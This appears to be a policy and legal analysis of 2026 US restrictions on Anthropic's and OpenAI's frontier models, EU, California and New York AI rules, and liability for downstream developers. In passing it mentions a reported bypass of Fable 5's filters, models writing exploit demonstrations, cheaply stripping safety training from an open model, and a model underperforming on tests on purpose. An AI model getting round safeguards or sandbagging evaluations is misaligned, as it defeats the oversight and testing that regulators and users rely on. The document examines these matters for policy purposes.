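The letter restricted only foreigners, but Anthropic cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) puts the time it had to comply at roughly 90 minutes. A payment card or an internet address gives some evidence of where a customer is but very little of their citizenship. Checking nationality is even harder when the customer is another company. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos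 5* points out that requests also come from internal tools and autonomous agents that staff of several nationalities may share. If a bank's coding assistant sends a request, Anthropic may not know that the programmer is Canadian. Americans therefore lost both models too, along with any products they had built on them.

Anthropic objected to the evidence as well as the remedy. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company wrote that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop all new releases by frontier developers. When it later tested other models on the same material, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested,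 including Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. The tests show that the Amazon report was weak evidence of any danger particular to Fable 5, and officials could probably have learned this in a few days by running the same prompts on other models. The tests don't show that Fable 5 was safe.

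Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon. The company had sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon then designated it a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

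### Is using a hosted model an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular item and takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two powers he relied on. One lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries.

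Both powers concern exports, and it isn't clear that Anthropic was exporting anything, because a user in Toronto who sends a question receives an answer and not the model's weights.

US law treats some transfers inside the country as exports. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in California, the law counts this as an export to that person's home country. But the rule applies only if the technology is released, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers it a considerable stretch to say that a chatbot's answers do this, since the user never sees the weights, the architecture or the code. This reasoning doesn't cover Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly with the weights. The Commerce Department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source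 code is transferred. Congress has been considering a Remote Access Security Act that would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters think it doesn't already have that power.

Commerce's best reply is probably that distillation lets a foreign laboratory acquire some of the technology without seeing the weights. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories of doing this. The essay responds by comparing distillation to reverse engineering ordinary software. An engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program with a lot of work, but the rule on transfers inside the country explicitly excludes finished programs.

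The letter's scope is also hard to justify. The rule on military intelligence names particular countries, including China and Russia, but Lutnick applied it to every foreign person, so a British hospital needed the same licence as a Chinese intelligence officer.

Before the letter became public, law professor Alan Rozenshtein wrote in Lawfare that the legal framework was at least "facially plausible". After Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser, wrote that it was "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all", as quoted in Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models*. If he was right, Anthropic may not have had to withdraw its models from the public. But a company that guesses wrong about export law faces heavy penalties, so few would risk ignoring the letter.

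Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers by imposing the controls. Commerce withdrew them a week later. In July the head of its export-control bureau, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision beforehand and that the law didn't require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

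### How the two models came back

Lutnick's second letter, on 26 June, let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to organisations listed in an annex, and to their foreign employees, without a licence. The annex named more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Fortune (2026). Fable 5 stayed offline for everyone.

Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5, even though it had fewer safeguards. Its safety depended on knowing who the users were, and officials could check a list of 100 names much faster than they could satisfy themselves that Fable 5's filters worked. The government had just seen a report of someone getting around those filters.

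On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block the reported technique. According to Spencer Fane, Lutnick wrote in his letter that the company had committed to detect and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. In its own announcement, Anthropic also promised designated agencies early access to any model that materially advances national security capabilities, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for their research.

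The Commerce Department reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or if Anthropic failed to keep its commitments. It did not define what would count as a failure, and it promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

Anthropic also announced on 30 June that it was still coordinating with the government to restore Mythos 5 to the rest of its Glasswing partners, including those abroad. The export controls had ended by then, so Anthropic seems to have accepted that the government would keep a say over its most restricted tier, perhaps to avoid another letter.

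### GPT-5.6 and approval by customer

Two White House offices, which handle cyber policy and science policy, asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 while the government worked on its review process. OpenAI agreed and so avoided a directive. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

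OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month. It knew it might have to stagger the launch but had not expected the government to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). On 26 June it released the model to around 20 companies. The restriction covered all three versions, including Luna, the fast, cheap one.

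Accounts differ on how much control the government had. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. But chief executive Sam Altman reportedly told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*). Altman's version fits better with the reporting that officials had approved the 20 companies.

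OpenAI didn't think GPT-5.6 was dangerous enough to justify the limits. It had placed the model below the Critical level in its own framework and thought the strongest version was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out complete attacks. It accepted the limits as the fastest way to a general release, but objected to making such a process the long-term default. On 8 July the administration approved a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

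### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the voluntary framework by its August deadline. They went over it with companies at the White House on 4 August but did not plan to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Only participating companies would get the details. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before the meeting, and that companies left out of the briefing could face a complicated choice about whether to join.

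The secrecy extended to the government's test results. Administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while they implemented the June order, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

The government has good reasons to classify the benchmark. If the NSA published the hacking tasks it uses, developers could train their models on them, and foreign governments would learn what the agency considers difficult. These reasons don't apply to the rules for choosing partners, the length of each stage or how to contest a decision. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* proposes a compromise for the threshold, in which officials keep the tests classified but publish a rough screen, based on compute or capability, so that developers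 know whether to expect a review.

The list of trusted partners has probably caused the most commercial trouble. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes membership as possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America", but there are no published criteria for joining. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected that the public would not learn who the partners are or how officials make their decisions. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported critics' concern that the government might be quietly deciding who gets a head start.

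The framework was still unpublished in mid-October. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, Conner (2026) asked which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from sharing their models with other governments. The last question matters to the UK, whose AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch. If the framework bans this sharing, the institute could lose early access to the models it most needs to study.

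Because of this secrecy, outsiders know less about how the government has handled later models. OpenAI began a phased release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*). OpenAI had concluded that Astra was at the company's Critical level, so it had its own reasons to start with a small group, and outsiders can't easily tell how much the government influenced the phasing. The government's role is clearer in Anthropic's Specialized Access tier, where officials help review each applicant and so have a say over individual customers even after the model is on the market.

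### Licensing in all but name?

Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the government has created a licensing system without admitting it. Officials set the standard a model must meet and decide who gets it early and when the public can have it. He concedes that no single step amounts to licensing, but he thinks a request means something different now that companies have seen what happened to Anthropic. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank much friendlier to the technology industry, reached a similar conclusion on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview. Its author had predicted when Trump signed the order that the voluntary programme would be a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime".

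Conner is most worried about favouritism. Under secret rules, he writes, an administration could name the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee, or delay one company's model while approving one from a rival that the president's family had invested in. He doesn't claim that either has happened. He also accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

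The opposing case starts with the order, which disclaims licensing and gives officials no power to reject a model. White House adviser David Sacks had insisted on this because he thought licensing would let the biggest laboratories capture their regulator. Just Security adds that the administration could not lawfully create a permit system without a statute, and that the courts would immediately stop it if it tried. Speed is another argument, because if somebody found a way to release a model's full hacking abilities, attackers could use them within hours, while Congress might take months to pass a law. The restrictions were also short. Anthropic's models were offline for 18 days, and OpenAI got its approval 12 days after the preview began.

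The critics have the better argument about June. Anthropic turned down a request to pause and lost two products within days of their launch. Two weeks later, OpenAI accepted terms that it disliked and thought unnecessary. The first event could explain the second even if nobody threatened OpenAI. An open licensing system would arguably have been easier on both companies, because applicants can usually find out what to submit, how long a decision takes and where to appeal.

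The courts were a weaker check than Just Security expected, because the controls ended before the lawsuit was more than a week old. A short restriction can have its intended effect and end before a judge considers the main question.

Still, both cases date from a single month before the framework existed, so they are weak evidence of how it has worked since. Officials could now be running a truly voluntary programme or approving every major release. The administration could settle much of this by publishing the framework.

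The argument from speed supports an emergency power that takes effect immediately and expires soon, but not keeping the criteria secret months later. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases if a statute sets out a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". So both the company that suffered most from the June directive and one of the directive's main critics agree that the power should exist, and differ with the administration mainly over how it should work.

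### The exemption for open-weight models

The framework will exempt lower-cost open models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). The exemption makes some practical sense. The review process depends on a developer being able to give its model to the government first, then to a few partners, then to everyone. A developer who publishes weights can share them privately beforehand, but has no control over users once the weights are public. Small developers may also lack the staff to support weeks of government testing. A review that applied only to American open models would do nothing about Chinese ones, which are among the strongest.

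The objection is that a letter like the one of 12 June could not recall an open-weight model, because nobody can withdraw such a model once it is released. If the government examines any models before release, it has the strongest reason to examine these.

The purpose of the exemption is also unclear. The framework applies only to models above the NSA's threshold, so the exemption affects only open models above it, which are the ones reviewers would most want to see. Because the framework is unpublished, it is hard to know whether officials have dealt with this, for example by exempting open models only up to a certain level of ability.

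Capable open models also make restrictions on closed ones less effective. Kimi K2.7, from the same Chinese series as the open-weight Kimi K3, reproduced everything in the Amazon report that led the government to restrict Fable 5. That was an unusually easy test, and the best closed models remain well ahead on harder attacks. But unless the threshold is revised regularly, the government will end up reviewing closed models for abilities that anyone can get by downloading an open one.

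### Putting the power into law

Several bills in Congress would replace parts of this arrangement with a statute.

- The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, a discussion draft, would require transparency, independent audits and security testing for frontier models.
- The AI Incident Reporting Act would make the Commerce Department tell congressional leaders and the relevant committees when it receives a report of a serious incident.
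- The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 would require developers to have certain models evaluated before deployment.
- The Remote Access Security Act would let Commerce regulate remote access to items under export control. This could remove much of the legal doubt about the June directive, but clear authority is a separate matter from fair procedure.

Conner points to two further bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to deal with some of the problems he describes. He would give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, subject to public disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional vote to overturn the restriction. These safeguards would apply whichever law an official used, so an administration could not avoid them by switching to export controls. They would also cover restrictions on open-weight models.

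Some of these checks would have changed the events of June. With mandatory disclosure, Anthropic's customers could have read the directive on the first day instead of waiting for Bloomberg to publish it. A judge could have asked whether other models produced the same results as Fable 5, which was the weakest point in the government's case. But the court would have had to sit within days and might have needed to hear classified evidence in private. Congress is a less promising check on an 18-day restriction because it would struggle to organise a vote in that time.

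Conner wanted hearings in the autumn or, failing that, wanted them at the top of the agenda for the next Congress, which sits from January 2027. Any bill that hasn't passed by then lapses, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. The Congressional Research Service has framed the basic choice as whether to keep the voluntary approach or require testing of some models before release.

### The EU, China and the UK

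In the EU, the developer initially decides who gets access to its model, and no official approves the customers beforehand. But the developer of a systemic-risk model must notify the European Commission, which can ask it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model under Article 93 of the AI Act and can fine it for refusing.

China comes closest to openly licensing AI services. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for services offered to the public that could influence public opinion. In practice, companies complete both before launch. The assessments focus largely on the content a service might show users, and much less on whether it could help them carry out a cyberattack.

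In the UK, the AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers. Its testers had worked on Fable 5's safeguards for weeks before the launch. British users still lost access to the model on 12 June, along with everyone else, under an American directive that the institute had no power to change.

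## What does the law ask of the developer, and what of those who build on the model?

AI statutes in the EU, California and New York require developers to study a model's risks, share some information about it and report serious incidents. None of them specifies which customers may use a dangerous model. They require much less of companies that build on the model, which can have trouble working out which rules apply to them.

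### Models and products under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has one set of rules for models and another for the products built on them, which it calls AI systems. Whoever puts a model or system on the EU market under their own name is its "provider". In the earlier example, Anthropic would be the provider of the model, the software company the provider of the coding assistant, and the bank a deployer.

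The rules divide models into two classes. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count a model as general-purpose if training it took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Training a model with a billion parameters on a large dataset takes about that much compute. The threshold is only indicative, and a model that can only transcribe speech isn't general-purpose even if training it took 10^24 FLOP.

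Every developer of a general-purpose model has to keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It also has to adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of its training data and give documentation to companies that build on the model. A developer outside the EU must appoint a representative there.

Above 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. The Commission can also place a model in this class if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists the extra duties:

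- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office;
- protect the model and the machines it runs on from theft and attack.

The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross 10^25 FLOP of training compute. The Commission expects developers to estimate the total before the main training run starts, so the notice can be due long before anyone has tested what the model can do.

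Developers that release open-weight models under a genuinely free licence don't have to prepare the documentation or appoint a representative, unless the model poses systemic risk.

A developer can argue that its model is less capable than its training compute suggests, but the Commission doesn't accept safeguards as a reason to take a model out of the class. By the same logic, limiting a model to vetted customers wouldn't take it out either, though the developer could present its access tiers as part of the risk reduction that the Act requires.

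Even a small release can trigger these duties. The Commission treats a model as on the market once a company supplies it to a customer in the EU as part of its business, even for free. Testing before release is mostly exempt, but Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, notes that it's unclear whether private previews for selected organisations count as testing or as a release. A programme like Project Glasswing would probably count as a release if it had members in the EU, because Anthropic set a price for the model and members used it on their own software.

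### What the developer has to tell downstream developers

The documentation for downstream developers covers the model's intended tasks and acceptable uses, its technical specifications, what a company needs to build it into a product, and where the training data came from. The model's developer must provide this without waiting for a request and keep it up to date. A downstream developer can complain to the AI Office if it thinks a model's developer is breaking the rules.

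This information helps a software company choose a model and describe its own product accurately. It is less useful when access changes, because the Commission's list doesn't include advance notice of tighter filters or of a model's withdrawal. The maker of the coding assistant would need a contract that requires such notice.

### The Code of Practice and the Commission's powers

Most large developers show that they comply by signing the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which sets out specific measures for each duty. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta didn't sign.

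The Commission mainly checks whether signatories are following the code, and it may reduce fines for those that have carried out its commitments. Following the code doesn't create a legal presumption that a developer complies with the Act. Developers that haven't signed have to explain how their own measures satisfy the Act, for example by comparing them with the code, and can expect more requests for information.

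The duties on models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, access a model to evaluate it, require corrective measures and impose fines, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could have to pay €600 million.

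A lack of staff may limit the Commission more than a lack of powers. According to Soares, the AI Office had 145 employees in July, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has asked for 38 more in the 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that wants the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the office should focus on the few developers with the most capable models.

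### High-risk products and their deployers

The AI Act's strictest product rules apply to high-risk systems, which it defines by their purpose. Some are regulated products, such as medical devices, or safety components of such products. Others are for sensitive uses in eight areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The provider of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, check its data, document how it works, make human oversight possible and show that it is accurate and robust.

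Deployers have separate duties under Article 26. They must follow the provider's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, and make sure any data they feed into the system suits its purpose. They must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, they must stop using it and tell the provider and the authorities. An employer must tell its workers before using such a system on them.

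These rules have little to do with the dangerous abilities that led companies to create access tiers. A tool that ranks job applicants is high-risk even if it runs on a weak model, while a tool that uses Mythos to find flaws in a bank's code probably isn't, because finding bugs isn't a listed purpose. This makes sense for a law meant to protect safety and individual rights, but it leaves the bank with few duties under the Act for its most dangerous software.

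The EU postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026, in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus. Technical standards and national authorities weren't ready in time for the original date of August 2026. These are the main dates now in force:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can investigate and fine those developers; deployers must label certain AI-generated content |
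| 2 August 2027 | Developers of models released before August 2025 must comply too |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment tools |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

The last two dates apply to deployers as well as providers. A company that already has a high-risk system on the market by the relevant date doesn't have to comply until it significantly changes the design, but systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change.

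The supervisor also depends on who made the product. If a developer builds a product on its own model, the AI Office generally supervises both. If another company builds the product, a national authority usually supervises it. National authorities also usually supervise deployers such as the bank. Two similar assistants could therefore have different regulators.

### When does fine-tuning make a new provider?

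Under the Commission's test, a downstream developer that retrains a model becomes the provider of the new version if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a practical guide, the Commission asks whether the retraining used more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

Suppose the original developer used 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which puts the model in the systemic-risk class. A third of that is 10^25 FLOP. If a downstream developer doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the Commission replaces it with the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk, and a third of that is about 3.3 × 10^24. The same fine-tune can then have a different legal result:

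| Compute for the fine-tune | Share of the original | Original compute known | Original compute unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 3.3% | Not a provider | Not a provider |
| 5 × 10^24 FLOP | 17% | Not a provider | Provider |
| 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP | 40% | Provider | Provider |

The middle row is awkward because, if the original developer keeps its training compute secret, a downstream developer can end up with a provider's duties that it would have avoided had it known the number. The Commission also allows companies' estimates to be off by 30%. If the original developer had actually used 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold would be a third of that, 1.3 × 10^25, and even the largest fine-tune in the table would fall below it.

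A company that fine-tunes a model on the largest scale must notify the Commission and take on the duties for systemic-risk models. Its technical documentation and training-data summary need to cover only its own changes, but it must assess the risks of a very capable model that someone else mostly trained.

Very few companies will reach that point. If the original model has 300 billion parameters, a company would have to train it on about 5.6 trillion tokens of text to use a third of the original training compute, according to the formula in the section on thresholds. Fine-tuning it on 100,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each takes 1.8 × 10^20 FLOP, about 1/55,000 of the threshold. The Commission accepts that few modifications qualify now and describes the rule as forward-looking.

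Customers of hosted models are even less likely to qualify. When a company fine-tunes a model through the developer's own service, the developer keeps the weights, and the Commission says control of them may be an important factor in deciding who made the modification. The one-third rule therefore matters mainly for open-weight models.

### When a product becomes high-risk

A downstream developer can take on the Act's duties for high-risk systems without training anything. Under Article 25, a company that changes the purpose of an AI system so that it becomes high-risk also becomes its provider. Schnurr gives the example of a company that licenses a general-purpose chat system and uses a prompt template to turn job applicants' CVs into a ranked shortlist. The company hasn't changed the model, but it has to put the tool through a conformity assessment, a formal check against the high-risk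 requirements, and register it in an EU database.

It is harder to say when ordinary office use becomes high-risk. Suppose a company gives all its staff a general assistant, and HR staff start using it to summarise CVs and compare candidates, though they still do the ranking themselves. Nobody decided to build a recruitment tool, but the assistant now influences who gets an interview. Schnurr warns that a low bar for treating such use as high-risk would turn many deployers into providers. He wrote the paper for CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose corporate members include Apple and Microsoft, but the concern applies at least as much to small companies without a legal department.

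Article 25 also fits poorly when an agent's own behaviour changes the system's purpose, because it assumes that a person or company made the change. For example, an agent with access to a company's files could start sorting job applications as one step in a larger task, without anyone having asked it to.

Replacing the model in a product that is already high-risk can also require a new conformity assessment. For example, the vendor of a recruitment tool may need one if it switches to a newer model and the tool's accuracy changes a lot, unless the first assessment anticipated the switch. A developer that restricts a model can force such a switch by withdrawing the model or passing some requests to a weaker one. A downstream developer would therefore be wise to include its fallback model in the first assessment.

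The original provider has to give a new provider information and technical access, unless it has clearly stated that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Another part of Article 25 requires suppliers of components to agree in writing what help they will give the maker of a high-risk system, with no such exception. Schnurr finds it unclear whether a supplier that has banned high-risk uses still owes that help. The Omnibus made breaches of either duty punishable by fines.

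### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". In March 2026 she signed amendments that bring it close to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

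The California and New York laws both cover developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and put heavier duties on the "large" developers among them. New York originally planned to use training costs above $100 million as a second test, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The amendments replaced this with a $500 million revenue test, which California also uses.

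Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. In California, the framework must explain how the company sets its thresholds for catastrophic capabilities and how it tests whether a model has reached them. The company chooses the thresholds, but if it breaks its framework, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty. This gives some legal force to documents like Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. A company can weaken a threshold as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

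California also requires developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and the report must include any general restrictions on the model's use. Large developers must also send summaries to the state describing the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. This duty could cover a model like Astra while it was still in development.

| | EU rules for systemic-risk models | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
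|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 |
| Revenue test | None | $500 million, for the heavier duties | $500 million, for the heavier duties |
| Serious incidents | Report without undue delay | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

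The developer of the model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP would have the EU's strictest duties, but neither California's nor New York's law would cover the model. The penalties differ even more. A developer with $20 billion in revenue might consider a $1 million fine small, though it would probably care more about the publicity. New York may supervise companies more closely than California does, because its amended law gives the Department of Financial Services broad powers to write and enforce rules.

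JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* notes that the RAISE Act doesn't regulate deployers as a separate class. SB 53 doesn't either. A bank in Manhattan that uses a coding assistant has no duties under the RAISE Act, and the assistant's maker has none unless it trains a frontier model itself. The act covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, so a developer can't avoid it by training in another state.

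California counts the compute used for fine-tuning and other later modifications towards a model's total. This is simple when a developer modifies its own model, but when a company adds a small fine-tune to somebody else's, it isn't obvious whether the total includes the original developer's compute. If it does, a company could become a frontier developer with a few hours of training, which would be strange for a law aimed at the largest companies.

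The federal government may challenge both laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider an obstacle to a "minimally burdensome" national standard, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order can't invalidate a state law without an act of Congress or a court ruling. Hochul still signed New York's amendments three months after the order.

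### Compute as a legal trigger

Training compute is known in advance, and regulators can use it without first agreeing on a test of danger. A capable model also can't lower its compute figure by performing badly on purpose, as it could with a test score. The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy but thinks it is the most suitable one at present.

Some of the compute threshold's imperfections come from the counting rules. When a developer distils a large model into a smaller one, it has to count the compute used to generate any private training data, but not the compute used to train the large model, which may be far greater. The smaller model could therefore be much more capable than its official compute total suggests.

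Better tools don't count either, because adding them involves no training. A downstream developer could therefore improve a model as much as the experimental scaffold improved Claude Opus 4.6 without adding to the official total.

For original models, the EU has a reasonable answer to these problems. The 10^25 threshold is only a presumption, the Commission can add capable models below it, and developers can argue that a model above it isn't among the most advanced. The Commission can also change the threshold. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that a review of the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, while work on the criteria for systemic risk had become a lower priority. Those priorities seem reversed if compute is becoming a worse guide to capability.

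The rule is much weaker for modified models. Suppose a rented AI chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour. The 10^25 FLOP needed to reach the threshold in the worked example would then take about 7 million chip-hours and cost about $14 million. Removing the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B cost researchers less than $200. Doing the same to a far more capable open-weight model could make it much more dangerous while using tens of thousands of times less compute than the threshold.

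The guidelines leave some room to deal with this, because the underlying test is whether a modification significantly changes the model's capabilities or systemic risk, and the one-third figure is only an indicator of that. The Commission's FAQ is less flexible and says that modifiers become providers "specifically" when they exceed a third. Neither document is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law definitively. But if the Court adopted the broader test, a hobbyist who stripped the safeguards from a model would owe the same evaluations and incident reports as OpenAI, and could not realistically produce them.

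### Should downstream developers have duties of their own?

Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) examine this gap in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*. They define a downstream developer as anyone who modifies another company's model, for example by fine-tuning or scaffolding. This definition covers far more companies than the EU's compute rule does.

The case for regulating downstream developers is that they can undo what the law requires of the original developer. If the original developer trains its model to refuse requests about chemical weapons, a downstream developer could override that training. Some would do this on purpose. Others might increase the danger by accident, for example by making a model better at a legitimate task that also has harmful uses. If the law covers only the original developer, the regulator may have no way to intervene when that developer's safeguards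 fail.

The case against regulating downstream developers is mostly practical. They range from individuals to large corporations, they are spread around the world, and their number is growing, so a single set of rules would suit few of them. Many lack the access or information to work out what risks they have added. Regulation also tends to cost small companies proportionally more, and these are often the companies that know enough about medicine or law to make a general model useful in those fields.

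Williams and colleagues compare three policies:

- Regulate downstream developers directly, perhaps by requiring some of them to test for new dangerous capabilities or report incidents.
- Require the original developer to guard against modifications, for example by limiting what customers can change.
- Pass no new regulation, but clarify how existing liability law applies and publish voluntary guidance.

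They expect the second to be necessary, and recommend voluntary guidance for everyone in the meantime. They would add direct duties only for downstream developers that can still raise risk to an unacceptable level after the original developer has met its own duties.

The second policy works best for hosted models, because the developer keeps control of them and can reasonably carry most of the responsibility. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a developer held responsible for its customers' modifications may become too restrictive. Fable 5's false alarms show that a developer can be too restrictive even without such a law.

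The original developer of an open-weight model can act only before release, for example by testing how easily someone could remove the safeguards. After release, only the people who modify and share copies can reduce the risk they add, so the case for placing duties directly on them is strongest for open-weight models.

Those duties should depend on what the company did and what it can reasonably know. A small company usually knows whether it removed a safeguard or trained a model to write exploits, even if it can't tell how much this would help an attacker. The law could require the company to disclose the change to the original developer or a regulator, and to report any misuse it discovers. Capability testing could be required only of companies with the staff to do it, or a public body could test the modified model. These rules would cover the $200 modification that the one-third rule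 misses, without requiring a full risk assessment from its maker. They would do little about someone who uploads a modified model anonymously.

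## Who answers for harm when several parties had a hand in it?

Most of the statutory duties on AI companies apply before anything goes wrong. After an attack, the victim wants to know who will pay for the damage, and usually several parties contributed to it. Suppose the programmer at the bank uses the coding assistant to break into a supplier's network. The programmer sent the request, the bank provided the tool, and the software company connected the tool to a model. The developer trained a model capable of the attack, and the developer's filters did not block the request.

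The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found it unclear whether existing liability law suits cases where several parties contributed to a harm. Outsiders rarely see enough of a developer's risk management to trace a harm to one design choice, and this is harder when agents work with little supervision. Neither American nor EU liability law has a special rule for models above a capability threshold, but crossing a threshold changes the facts a court would consider, mostly to the developer's disadvantage.

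### What makes a party responsible

The programmer is the most direct cause of the break-in. The developer's share of the responsibility depends partly on what would have happened without its model. If any free tool would have worked as well, the model made little difference. A developer that has placed its model above a threshold will struggle to argue this, because companies often define thresholds relative to what attackers could already do with older tools.

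The developer could also say that it could not have foreseen this particular attack. Some scholars reply that failures of this kind are foreseeable as a class even when nobody can predict the individual case. *Acting with AI* (2026) accepts that this may establish a duty of care, but points out that it doesn't help divide the fault. The bank and the software company could also foresee that somebody might misuse a coding assistant. Above a threshold, however, the developer has studied the danger and written it down. *Operational Agency* (2026) notes that American courts have long accepted a company's own safety reports and risk analyses as evidence of what it knew.

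*Operational Agency* compares AI developers with the tug operator in a well-known American case from 1932, who lost barges in a storm because the tugs had no working radio to receive the forecast. It says a developer that ignores its own test results is arguably in a worse position, because the tug operator never received the warning. An unwelcome side effect is that companies that test carefully produce more evidence against themselves than careless ones do. Courts can reduce this problem by asking what a careful developer would have found.

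Economists tend to favour putting the cost on whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply, since that party then has a reason to prevent it. American judges sometimes use a related formula, under which a party is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent:

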